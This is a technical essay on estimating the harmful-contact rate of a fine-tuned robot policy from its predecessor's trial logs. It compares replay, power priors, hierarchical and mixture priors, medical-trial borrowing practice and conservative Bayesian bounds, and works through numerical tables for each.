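*ALOE* (2026), a method for improving π0.5 from recorded data, treats the exact likelihood of an action chunk as intractable and uses the training loss instead. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) similarly approximates the ratio between two policies as the exponential of the difference between their losses. A rough ratio can be good enough to guide training, but in a safety estimate, a consistent 1% overestimate per step would multiply the weight of a 500-step trial by 145.

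A newer approach changes the policy to make its probabilities easier to calculate. *Stochastic Self-Distillation for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds random noise inside the process that generates an action and derives a formula for the resulting density. The formula holds only for a given value of an extra random variable, and one of its terms is estimated from a single random sample. The method was built for training, and it would not help if the trial record contains no failures.

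Weighting is more useful for choosing new trials, as in the importance sampling used in self-driving car research. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies that method to the Go2 robot, which failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. At that rate, random testing would take about 2,800 runs to produce one failure. The researchers set the probability of choosing each scenario themselves, so they could calculate the weights, and the extra failures provided more data for estimating the failure rate.

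### A proven case in image classification

Statistical evidence does transfer reliably between versions in one neighbouring field. Randomized smoothing is a way to guarantee that small changes to an image won't alter a classifier's answer. It adds random noise to the image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least q, with q above one half, no change to the image smaller than the following radius can alter it:

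radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(q).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee holds for only one set of weights, so a developer who compresses the network to fit on a smaller device normally has to repeat the whole procedure, which can take hours for 500 images.

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed how to reuse the earlier work in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*. They measure the disparity ζ, an upper limit on the probability that the old and new networks give different answers to the same noisy image. They prove that if the old network gives an answer with probability at least q, the new one gives it with probability at least q − ζ. The new radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(q − ζ), if q − ζ is above one half. For example, if q is 0.80, σ is 1 and ζ is 0.01, the radius shrinks only from 0.84 to 0.81.

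The reasoning and the use of matched randomness are the same as for the replay bound. The method stores the seeds that produced the original noise, recreates the same noisy images and runs only the new network on those images. Each of the two estimates has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the combined guarantee has at most a 0.2% chance of being wrong.

Light compression produced small disparities. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers gave an average disparity of 0.009 for a network trained on small images and 0.006 for one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Removing the smallest 10% of the weights gave averages of 0.010 and 0.008. In the best case, the method cut certification time from 2.91 hours to 0.71 hours, a 4.1-fold speedup. On ImageNet, the speedup in the same experiment was 1.24 to 1.33 times.

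Larger changes sometimes removed the advantage. When Ugare and colleagues pruned 20% of the weights, average speedups ranged from 0.87 to 1.63 times, where anything below 1 is slower than starting again. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, note that the method relies on outputs differing by no more than about 1%. They adapted it to classifiers whose categories users describe in words, and got speedups of 0.94 to 1.68 times.

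Unlike these classifiers, which produce one output per input, a robot policy acts hundreds of times per trial, and each action affects the next observation. If two policies disagreed on 1% of steps, with each step independent of the others, about 99% of 500-step trials would contain at least one disagreement.

The method also saves samples mainly when q is well below 1. When q exceeds a threshold of 0.99 or 0.995, Ugare and colleagues switch back to ordinary certification of the new network, because measuring the disparity no longer helps. A requirement that a robot avoid harmful contact in 999 of 1,000 trials exceeds that threshold. Replay still takes about as many trials as a full re-test would, but it saves money because a computer runs them.

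Counting failures and deviations as one event gives a tighter limit than adding a separate limit for each, as the classifier theorem does. With 3,000 clean logs and no deviations, the combined count gives a limit of 0.998 in 1,000. If the developer instead split the 5% risk equally between two limits, the limits on version A's failures and on version B's deviations would each be 1.23 in 1,000. Their sum, about 2.5 in 1,000, would not meet the requirement.

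Nirala and colleagues gained far more by storing the network's internal summary of each noisy image and reusing it, which made certification 46 times faster. They could reuse the summaries because a new description changes only the text side of their classifiers. A robot developer who retrains only the part of the policy that computes movements could likewise store and reuse summaries of the 1.5 million logged steps.

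### When similar errors hide different behaviour

Exact matching is so strict that a developer may prefer a looser measure, such as the average difference between a policy's actions and recorded actions. Cowling's validation study tested how well such a measure predicts what a robot does. It scored 82 saved models on 25 demonstrations kept out of training and compared the scores with 930 trials on a real arm.

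The four SmolVLA models trained on 200 demonstrations had average action errors within about 1% of one another, but they started the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten trials. Action error was just as misleading for comparing different kinds of policy. Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed recordings had the lowest error of all but hardly ever started the arm.

The demonstrations could not reveal that a policy would fail to start the arm, because the human operator always moved it. The most similar frames were from the pause at the start of each recording, but holding still was correct there, so a policy that never starts does well on them. Among SmolVLA trials in which the arm started, models with lower error succeeded more often, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The correlation between error and how often the arm started was only −0.18.

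These results don't contradict the replay bound, which concerns exact agreement with version A on the robot's own trials. If version A started moving where version B would have stayed still, an exact comparison would find the difference at the first movement, but a comparison with a tolerance might miss it. Suppose version A starts slowly, at half a degree per step, and the tolerance is one degree. Staying still is then within the tolerance at every early step. The later images in the log show the arm already moving, and version B may well continue correctly from there. Replay would then report no deviation, even though version B would never start moving if it controlled the robot.

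Cowling proposes a separate test for this: show the policy the opening frames, with the arm still at rest, and check whether its planned actions would move the arm within a second. A developer using a tolerance could do the same throughout a trial by adding up version B's planned movement over a second or more instead of comparing single steps.

The opposite change, where version A stayed still in some of its 3,000 trials but version B would move, is more worrying for safety. The logs contain no images of what would happen after B moved, and running a trial on the robot is the only way to get them.

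## Giving old trials a reduced weight

Replay helps little when fine-tuning has changed most of version B's movements, or when version A's logs are incomplete. The developer may still believe that the two versions are about equally safe, and a Bayesian assessor can use that belief to count the old trials at a reduced weight. Medical statisticians developed the main methods for doing this, because they often want to supplement a small trial with data from earlier ones.

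### Counting each old trial as a fraction of a new one

The simplest method is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old results to a power w between 0 and 1. A w of 0 discards the old data, and a w of 1 pools them with the new data at full weight (Reznik 2026, *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*). When each trial either passes or fails, this is the same as multiplying the old counts by w.

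The assessor starts from the uniform prior. In standard notation this is Beta(1, 1), where the first number is one plus the failures counted so far and the second is one plus the clean trials. Version A's 3,000 clean trials change it to Beta(1, 1 + 3,000w), and n clean trials of version B change that to Beta(1, 1 + 3,000w + n). The probability that version B's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 is then

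1 − 0.999^(1 + 3,000w + n),

which reaches 95% once 3,000w + n is at least 2,994.

| w | Confidence before any new trials | New clean trials needed | Robot-hours | Chance of approval if version B fails 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 294 | 25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 1,494 | 125 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 2,694 | 225 | 7% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 2,994 | 250 | 5% |

Setting w to 1 is a stronger assumption than it seems. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that reusing the old system's distribution directly can be optimistic even if the new system is certain to be no worse. The power prior also gives less weight to old failures. If version A caused six harmful contacts, a w of 0.1 would count them as 0.6 of a contact, so a low weight is cautious only when the old record is good.

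The last column of the table shows how running fewer new trials raises the chance of approving a version that fails 1 in 1,000 trials. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) proved in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* that no method of borrowing can avoid this increase in tests of this kind. The old record is already fixed when the new trials begin, so only the new results can change the decision. If the developer wants to keep that chance to at most 5%, version B needs 2,995 clean trials, whatever version A's record.

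In one example, 40 children receive a cancer treatment after 12 of 40 adults responded to it. Without the adult data, 13 children must respond to show that the response rate is above 20%, and the false-positive rate is 4.3%. If the adult data are given half weight, only 12 children must respond, but the false-positive rate rises to 8.8%. To bring that rate back within the 5% limit, 13 children must again respond.

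Kopp-Schneider and colleagues still recommend borrowing when the old information is trustworthy, because the final decision is then more likely to be right. The developer and the assessor disagree about whether the old information can be trusted for version B. The weight given to the old trials is a claim about how far they apply to version B, and that claim needs its own evidence.

### Treating versions as draws from one process

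A hierarchical model, also called a two-stage model, sets the weight based on how much past versions differed. It assumes that the development process produces versions whose failure probabilities scatter around some average, and that each version's trials reflect its own failure probability. The model gives version A's record almost full weight if past versions were nearly identical, and very little if they varied widely.

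*ANPP* (2024) describes earlier work by Chen and Ibrahim that links the power-prior weight to this scatter. For rare failures, a rough form of the link is

w = 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × n × p × τ²),

where n is the number of old trials, p is a typical failure probability and τ is the standard deviation of the versions' failure probabilities on a natural-log scale.

The difficulty is estimating τ. Suppose the developer knew the exact failure probabilities of three earlier versions, and they were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 in 1,000. The estimate of τ is 0.69, but with three values its 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 4.4. Across that interval, w for 3,000 old trials falls from 0.76 to 0.02, and the number of new clean trials version B needs rises from about 700 to more than 2,900. The upper end of the interval is 32 times the estimate with two earlier versions and 1.8 times with ten, but few developers have tested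 ten versions thoroughly.

Real records are even less informative. Three versions with 3,000 clean trials each could be equally safe, or one could be a thousand times safer than another, so the answer depends mostly on the assessor's prior for τ. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator FDA, warns that a prior meant to be uninformative can have a large effect when the data provide little information about a parameter. Littlewood and colleagues raise a similar objection to two-stage models for software, arguing that an assessor can hardly justify a full distribution over every possible relationship between several systems.

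These models also assume that each version is an independent draw from the process, but version B's training began from version A's weights. Version B may therefore be much more similar to version A than an unrelated version would be, in which case the models discount the old record too heavily. But it may also share a weakness with every earlier version, which the variation among those versions would not reveal.

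The order of the versions matters too. FDA calls outcomes exchangeable if someone who saw the values without their labels would have no basis for guessing which label belongs to which value. Someone shown the failure probabilities of five successive versions might well guess that the lowest belongs to the newest. Instead of treating the versions as exchangeable, the developer could model the change from each version to the next. This fits fine-tuning better, but with three versions there are only two changes to learn from.

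### Mixing the old record with doubt

A robust mixture prior allows for the possibility that the old record doesn't apply at all. The assessor gives part of the prior to a distribution based on version A's record and the rest to a more doubtful distribution. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) treats the two parts as competing models, one in favour of borrowing and one in favour of ignoring the past. Version B's trials then shift weight towards whichever part predicted them better:

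new odds on A's record = old odds × (chance of B's results if A's record applies ÷ chance if the doubtful part applies).

Suppose the assessor splits the prior equally between version A's record, Beta(1, 3001), and the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1). Confidence that version B's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 starts at about 48%. Version B then completes 300 clean trials. The probability of that result was 3,001 ÷ 3,301, or 91%, under version A's record and 1 ÷ 301, or 0.3%, under the uniform distribution. The odds favoring version A's record therefore rise from even to about 274 to 1, and confidence rises to 96%. The developer has used 300 trials to meet a requirement that normally takes almost 3,000.

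This result comes from a poor choice of distribution for the doubtful half. The uniform distribution implies that version B would fail half its trials on average, whereas a realistic worry is that it causes harmful contact once in a few hundred trials. Beta(1, 301) represents that worry much better.

| Doubtful half | Confidence at the start | After 300 clean trials | After 300 trials with one harmful contact | Clean trials needed for 95% |
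|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 48% | 96% | 81% | 132 |
| Beta(1, 301) | 61% | 78% | 30% | 1,355 |

With the uniform half, even one harmful contact in 300 trials makes the assessor more confident, because that rate is far closer to the rate expected from version A's record than to a 50% failure rate. A version B that causes harmful contact in 1 of 200 trials, five times the limit, would complete the required 132 clean trials about half the time.

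*Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) notes that a very spread-out doubtful part may look harmless but pushes weight onto the old data. Statisticians know the general problem as Lindley's paradox. In *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025), Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues simulated a trial with an extremely spread-out doubtful part. The old data kept essentially all the weight, however badly they conflicted with the new data.

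Ratta and colleagues conclude that the assessor must choose the split and the vagueness together. Very different pairs can give almost the same answer. In the robot example, a prior with 99% on the uniform distribution and 1% on version A's record also gives about 78% after 300 clean trials. Reporting "50% confidence in the old record" therefore gives little information unless the assessor also specifies the distribution that gets the other 50%.

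### Why clean trials cannot expose a weight that is too high

Setting the weight from version B's results can give the old trials full weight over a range of outcomes. Empirical Bayes, one method that Kopp-Schneider and colleagues examined, picks the w that makes the new results most probable. In their example, it gave the adult data full weight whenever between 9 and 16 of the 40 children responded.

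This would work very badly for version B. A higher w always makes a clean trial more probable, so the method sets w to 1 after a single clean trial, and the developer could then approve version B immediately.

A more cautious method, the normalised power prior, gives w its own prior distribution and updates it along with the failure probability. Shen (2023) proved in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that, for a broad class of models, the weight falls to zero as data accumulate if the old and new data differ at all, but does not settle at 1 if they fully agree. In the robot example, if the assessor starts with a uniform distribution for w, its average rises from 0.5 to 0.56 after 300 clean trials and never exceeds two-thirds, however many clean trials version B completes. But the average still rises with every clean trial, even if version B is unsafe.

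These methods were designed for medical trials, where outcomes such as recovery are common and a difference between old and new patients soon shows. In version B's trials, only a harmful contact can contradict version A's record. If version B fails 1 in 500 trials, twice the limit, it still has a 55% chance of completing the 294 trials that a w of 0.9 requires without a harmful contact. A 95% chance of catching a version that fails right at the limit would take a full re-test, which would make borrowing from the old trials unnecessary.

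### Finding reasons for a weight

The evidence for the weight w therefore has to come from outside version B's clean trials. The deviation rate from replay is one candidate, but a rate of 10% does not justify setting w to 0.9, because the deviations may be concentrated in the dangerous trials.

Similarity in outcomes can also mislead. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* sets the weight to the probability that the old and new rates are equivalent, so the developer must choose how large a difference still counts as equivalent. If the developer accepted a difference of five percentage points, which is far more than the whole permitted failure rate, 100 clean trials would give a w of about 0.99 and version B would pass.

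Reznik derived a formula for the best weight when the difference between old and new is known. For a single failure probability it is

w = 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × n × D),

where n is the number of old trials and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between one old result and one new one. The number of old trials worth borrowing can never exceed 1 ÷ 2D, however long the old record is. Reznik also shows that a large old data set that doesn't match, used at full weight, can be far worse than no old data.

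The formula gives the best w for predicting new results, which is a different aim from avoiding an unsafe approval. Suppose version A fails 1 in 2,000 trials and version B fails 1 in 1,000. The formula gives a w of 0.52, although version B does not meet the requirement. Version B would then need 1,433 trials without a failure, and would have a 24% chance of achieving that. The general formula also relies on large-sample approximations, which are rough when 3,000 trials produce only one or two failures. And the developer can't calculate D without already knowing version B's failure probability. Reznik replies that an order-of-magnitude estimate is enough, since doubling the weight barely affects the quality of predictions. But raising w from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the chance of approving a version that fails 1 in 1,000 trials, from 11% to 22%.

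Past updates would be the most direct evidence if the developer had measured rare failures before and after each one. Frequent failures, such as dropped cups, are much easier to compare across updates, but a developer who relied on them would have to argue that harmful contacts change in a similar way. The ManiGuard results give some reason to doubt this, because similar success rates went with different violation rates.

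That leaves expert judgement, but people find it hard to put a number on w. Ratta and colleagues therefore suggest asking clinicians which observable result in the new trial would leave them evenly split on whether the old data were relevant, and calculating the prior from the answer. Similarly, an assessor could ask engineers how many harmful contacts in 1,000 trials of version B would leave them evenly split on whether version A's record was relevant. If they answer "one", a prior that still favours that record after one contact in 300 trials misrepresents their view.

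### Lessons from medical trials

FDA has approved treatments based partly on borrowed data. It cites Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections approved in 2022. The main analysis of the final trial formally included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product. In nonbinding draft guidance published in January 2026, FDA tells companies to justify the relevance of the old data, fix the prior in advance and state how many patients' worth of data the prior represents. It also asks them to plan for conflict between old and new results and to repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors.

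It warns that in a children's trial, adult results given full weight would often be enough to meet the standard for success, whatever happened to the children. Similarly, in the robot example, setting w to 1 makes version A's record enough for version B to meet the standard, whatever B's own results.

FDA doesn't require every trial that borrows data from earlier trials to meet the usual false-positive limit. It argues that if a prior assumes the treatment has an effect, it makes little sense to judge that prior by what happens when the treatment has none. That argument is weaker for a robot, because version B is being tested in case it is unsafe. FDA still asks companies to simulate the case of no effect. The last column of the first table shows the robot equivalent.

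Choosing which old data to borrow can introduce bias before anyone chooses a weight. In *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, Chiam, König and Posch (2026) used a mixture prior to simulate trials that could borrow from eight earlier groups of patients. The nominal false-positive rate was 2.5%. The actual rate was 2.6% when the trial borrowed from all eight groups and 6.2% when the researchers picked the groups that gave the best chance of success. When outcomes had drifted over time, the rate was 4.0% even with all eight groups.

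They also reanalysed a small trial of secukinumab for a form of spinal arthritis, in which 14 of 24 treated patients and 1 of 6 on placebo improved. By itself, the trial gave a 95.9% probability that the drug worked, short of the 97.5% needed. Adding all eight earlier placebo groups raised this to 99.4% and left the estimated benefit at about 33 percentage points. Using only the most favourable group raised the estimated benefit to 44 percentage points.

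A robot developer has similar choices, such as whether to leave out data from an old version that hit someone or from a session with a faulty gripper. Chiam and colleagues recommend settling the list of old data before the new trial starts, recording the reason for every exclusion, and repeating the analysis with individual sources left out. They report that a 2025 draft from the British medicines regulator also requires companies to specify and lock the outside comparison data in advance. The European Medicines Agency is preparing its own advice on outside control groups and expects to adopt it by mid-2027, according to its *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026).

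Before the first trial of version B, the developer would write down w, the reasons for choosing it and the planned number of trials, and would later report the result under other weights as well. If version B completes the 1,494 clean trials required at a w of 0.5, confidence that it meets the limit is 95%. For an assessor who prefers a w of 0.25, the same results would give 89% confidence, and for one who gives the old record no credit, they would give 78%.

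## Claims that rest on the new version being no worse

An assessor who can't defend a particular weight for the old trials may still hold the simpler belief that version B is probably no worse than version A. Regulators already accept arguments of this kind. Littlewood and colleagues point to the FDA, which clears some new medical devices as substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and to French railway law, which requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as the old one. They knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on their confidence in such a claim. Researchers at City, University of London and their collaborators have worked out what follows when an assessor puts a number on that confidence.

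### Reasoning from a few stated beliefs

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior distribution over all possible failure probabilities. Few assessors can justify that much detail, and when the trials contain no failures, the details they make up can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only beliefs the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that this policy fails in at most 1 in 10,000 trials". Many priors fit that statement, and the method reports the worst conclusion that any of them leads to.

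For a single policy, let b be the required limit, g a stricter engineering goal, and θ the assessor's confidence before the trials that the policy meets the goal. Zhao and colleagues proved that after a clean run, the worst prior has only two points. It puts θ exactly at g, the highest failure probability that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above b, where the policy is unacceptable but has the best possible chance of passing the trials. After n clean trials,

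confidence that p is at most b = θ(1 − g)^n ÷ [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

The table applies this to a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a goal of 1 in 10,000.

| Confidence in the goal before the trials | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The method takes fewer trials than the 2,995 required by the ordinary zero-failure bound only if the assessor starts out at least 56% sure that the goal is met. Each clean trial multiplies the assessor's odds by the same small factor, and the odds must reach 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which only have to about double, while one who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which have to grow by a factor of 171.

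For self-driving cars, the same formula gives 69 million miles for an assessor who starts with a 90% prior belief and 476 million for one who starts with 10%. The RAND estimate lies between them because it uses no prior belief.

No number of clean trials can support a limit stricter than g, because the worst prior puts nothing below it. A failure also greatly increases the evidence needed. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a car had caused one death, and the uniform prior required 1.15 billion miles to support a given limit. The conservative method required 3.88 billion, even for an assessor who started with 90% confidence. After a death, the worst prior moves that 90% down to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, one death in 10^15 miles. A car that safe would almost certainly not have caused the death, so the death is strong evidence for the other 10%.

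### One belief about two versions

Littlewood and colleagues extended the method to an old system and its replacement. The assessor's prior becomes a joint distribution over p_A and p_B. The assessor states one number about how the two are related, the confidence in improvement c, which is the probability that p_B is no higher than p_A.

Suppose first that the assessor knows p_A exactly. With probability c, version B is no worse, and the highest p_B can then be is p_A. With probability 1 − c it is worse, and nothing the assessor has said prevents it from failing every time. So

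expected p_B ≤ c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p_A)c.

The expected p_B is the probability that version B fails its next trial, taking into account everything the assessor is unsure about. If p_A is 0.001 and c is 0.9, the upper limit on the expected p_B is about 0.101. Almost all of that comes from the 10% chance that B is worse than A.

An assessor usually has only a confidence bound for version A. Suppose there is a 1% chance that p_A is above 0.001. In the worst case, this never coincides with the 10% chance that version B is worse, which leaves an 89% chance that version A meets its limit and version B is no worse. Version B's expected failure probability can then be as high as 1 − 0.89 × 0.999, or 0.111.

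A few clean trials reduce this figure quickly, because a policy that always fails can't pass any. The worst prior then places the doubtful 11% at a failure probability low enough that version B could still pass the trials.

| Clean trials of version B | Failure probability assigned to the doubtful 11% | Worst-case expected p_B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.00104 |
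| 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |

The last column never falls below 0.001, however many clean trials follow, because the assessor has claimed only that version A meets that limit and that version B is no worse than version A. To get a lower figure, the assessor must say how likely version A is to be much safer than its limit. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is also 50% sure that the old system has no faults, and 10,000 clean trials then reduce the figure to 0.000037. That belief may be reasonable for a simple shutdown program, but it would be hard to defend for a neural network that moves an arm.

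### Why version A's distribution is too generous for version B

Suppose the assessor has a full distribution for p_A and is certain that version B is no worse than version A. Using that distribution as the prior for version B, as a power prior at full weight does, treats the two versions as equal. This is the worst case before any trials of version B, but it becomes optimistic after some clean trials.

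For example, suppose version A is equally likely to fail 1 in 10 trials or 1 in 10,000, and version B completes 100 trials without a failure. If version B has the same two possible rates, the trials almost rule out the 1 in 10 rate, and its expected failure probability drops to about 1 in 9,700. But "no worse" also allows version B to fail 1 in 100 trials whenever version A fails 1 in 10. This version B is never less safe than version A and is sometimes ten times safer. But after 100 clean trials, there is still a 27% chance that it fails 1 in 100, and its expected failure probability is about 1 in 360. The estimates differ because copying version A's distribution leaves out moderately bad failure rates, which are harder to rule out with clean trials than very bad ones.

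In Littlewood and colleagues' figures, the gap grows with the number of trials. They gave the old system a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, which has an average failure probability of 0.999 in 1,000. The table below gives expected failures per 1,000 trials. The second column is the ordinary Bayesian result, 0.9 ÷ (900.9 + n), and the third and fourth are their worst cases.

| Clean trials of the new system | Old system's distribution reused | Worst case if certainly no worse | Worst case if 90% sure it is no worse |
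|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.473 | 0.500 | 0.645 |
| 10,000 | 0.083 | 0.138 | 0.237 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.114 |

The shortcut's result is only about 5% too low after 1,000 trials, but it is too low by a factor of three after 100,000. With 90% confidence that the new version is no worse, the worst case never falls below 0.086, because the remaining 10% doubt can cover exactly the cases where the old system is safest.

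### When a longer record for version A counts against version B

These figures are expected failure probabilities, whereas the requirement for version B is 95% confidence in a limit. An assessor can't reuse the worst prior for one claim to calculate the other, because a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress this in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, where they solve the general problem of finding the lowest probability that the next m trials will all be clean. Suppose an assessor was 90% sure that the policy met a goal of 1 failure in 10,000 trials, and then saw 100 clean trials. For confidence in the 1-in-1,000 limit, the worst prior puts the remaining 10% of the probability just above 1 in 1,000. For the chance that the next 1,000 trials are clean, their solution puts that 10% at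 about 1 in 390. That chance is then 83.9%, rather than the 85.5% that the first prior would give.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, worked out the two-version case for confidence in a limit. They distinguished two kinds of belief about improvement. The weaker is a single overall probability that version B is no worse than version A. The stronger applies the same probability within each of several ranges of p_A, so that version B is as likely to be no worse when version A is excellent as when it is poor. The evidence determines which belief an assessor may use.

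| What changed | Belief it supports | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A better development process produced a replacement | No worse overall | The new system may be an unusually poor product of its process, or the old one unusually good |
| Engineers removed known faults | No worse, whatever the old failure rate | Repairs sometimes introduce new faults |
| The system moves from tests with extra demands that strain its hardware to normal use | No worse, whatever the old failure rate | The testers may have misjudged which demands are hard |
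| The same, but the extra demands are of kinds that often expose software faults | Lower failure rate on average | This system may not follow the usual pattern |
| An off-the-shelf product moves to a milder setting | No worse overall | It may prove less reliable there, possibly seriously so |

An added safety monitor also supports the stronger belief. The mathematics also applies when the system stays the same and its surroundings change, as in the last three rows. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an inertial platform from the Ariane 4 rocket that engineers reused in Ariane 5. The belief that the new conditions were no more demanding turned out to be wrong.

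Salako and colleagues then calculated how far a new version of a self-driving car must drive without a death. The limit was one death in 100 million miles and the goal one in 10 billion. The assessor was 90% sure of the goal for each version and 95% sure overall that the new one was no worse. A car assessed alone, with the same 90% belief, would need 75.5 million miles. Their formula gives these distances when the old version has a record:

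| Deathless miles by version A | Deathless miles version B needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |
| 100 billion | 1 billion |

The most helpful record for version A is about 460 million miles long. Under two other sets of beliefs, the best lengths were 475 million and 529 million miles. Beyond the best length, more favorable evidence about version A increases the testing that version B needs, without limit.

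The cause is one point in the worst prior, which assigns 5% probability to a pair in which version A is as safe as technology allows, with one death in 10^15 miles, and version B just misses its limit. A version A that only met its goal would cause about ten deaths in 100 billion miles, so if it has caused none, it is almost certainly far safer than the goal. The assessor said that version B was 95% likely to be no worse overall, which allows all of the 5% doubt to be assigned to this pair.

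The robot's 3,000 trials are too few for this problem to arise. With the limit at 1 failure in 1,000 trials and the goal again a hundred times lower, version A's record would help most at about 4,600 trials. Version B would need 755 clean trials by itself and 192 with version A's record. But these figures assume an assessor who was already 90% sure that each version fails in at most 1 in 100,000 trials, and nobody has published evidence that strong for a VLA.

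Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to the belief that if version A is excellent, version B must be inadequate. They advise an assessor who arrives at such a prior to look for evidence missing from the stated beliefs, or for a mistake in turning the evidence into probabilities. They also warn that an absurd-looking prior can be the extreme case of a plausible set of beliefs, and that an assessor may not discard that set just because its conclusion is unwelcome.

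A longer clean record for version A is a good reason to be less sure that a retrained version B matches it, but not a reason to think that version B exceeds the limit of 1 failure in 1,000 trials. Training results vary by chance, as they did when Spigler retrained policies with new seeds. If version A has an exceptionally long clean record, it may owe some of its safety to a lucky training run, and an update that changes much of its behaviour will probably give a more ordinary result. An assessor can separate the two conclusions by also stating how likely version B is to meet the limit if version A is excellent. Salako and Muhammad point out that a worst-case prior is not what the assessor believes, and that the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the stated beliefs become more detailed.

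### Improvement whatever version A's true failure rate

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, removed the effect by strengthening the belief. Under unconditional improvement, version B is no worse with probability c for every possible value of p_A, so the doubt can't gather where version A is safest. More clean trials of version A then always help, up to a ceiling. With an extremely long record for version A, the worst-case confidence in version B becomes

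c(1 − g)^n ÷ [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − b)^n],

where n is the number of clean trials of version B. This is the single-policy formula with c in place of θ. Before version B has had any trials, even a limitless clean record for version A guarantees a confidence of only c. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that if a regulator required no more confidence than c, the developer could in theory skip testing version B altogether.

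Version A's record is finite, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose the assessor started with a uniform prior for p_A, so that the 3,000 clean trials give a Beta(1, 3001) posterior, and has the same confidence c that version B is no worse whatever p_A is. In the worst case, if version A meets the limit, version B's failure probability equals version A's with probability c and is just above the limit otherwise. If version A misses the limit, version B does too.

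| c | Confidence in version B before testing | Clean trials needed, approximately | Robot-hours | Chance of approval if version B fails 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 99% | 94% | 245 | 20 | 78% |
| 95% | 90% | 955 | 80 | 38% |
| 90% | 86% | 1,530 | 128 | 22% |
| 80% | 76% | 2,290 | 191 | 10% |
| 50% | 48% | 3,780 | 315 | 2% |

If the assessor is 90% confident that the new version is no worse, the old record halves the testing needed. Below about 67% confidence, it saves nothing. As with the power prior, every trial saved makes it easier for an unsafe version to pass. The method is conservative only about beliefs the assessor has left unstated, so it doesn't protect against a stated belief that is wrong.

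In *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) studied a related model and found that evidence from before a change contributes most while experience after it is still limited. They also found that the value of the earlier evidence depends on how strong the analysis of the change is.

### What could justify the confidence for a retrained policy

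For software repairs, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that c = 0.5 would be a cautious choice, because programmers who try to fix a fault succeed more often than they make things worse. In the table above, 0.5 is too low to be useful. It may not even be cautious for version B, which was fine-tuned to learn from new demonstrations rather than to remove an identified fault. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a change made to improve performance does not imply better safety. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports simulations in which further training made a driving system safer by itself but less safe in combination with its safety monitor.

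Another difficulty is that c measures the direction of a change but not its size. Suppose a kind of update has almost no effect on safety, raising the harmful-contact rate by 1% half the time and lowering it by 1% the other half. The correct value of c would be 0.5, and the worst-case calculation would then treat half of all such updates as potentially disastrous.

A belief with a tolerance is more natural, for example 95% confidence that version B is at most 10% worse than version A, whatever version A's true rate. By the same worst-case calculation, version B would then need about 1,180 clean trials, compared with 955 for a strict "no worse" belief at the same confidence. The increase is small, and the looser belief is far easier to hold about an update that changes behaviour only slightly. But widening the tolerance to "at most twice as bad" raises the requirement to about 2,660 trials,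 close to a full re-test, because version A's record gives only 78% confidence that its own rate is below half the limit.

The developer's history of updates is the best source for the probability that the new version is no worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give "a thoroughly retrained ML component" as an example of a change that calls for a joint prior on the failure rates of the old and new versions. They recommend basing an assessor's initial confidence that a system is sound on the share of similar systems that proved sound, with caution about the quality of the data. Salako and colleagues likewise say that confidence in improvement should reflect how often similar changes have reduced reliability.

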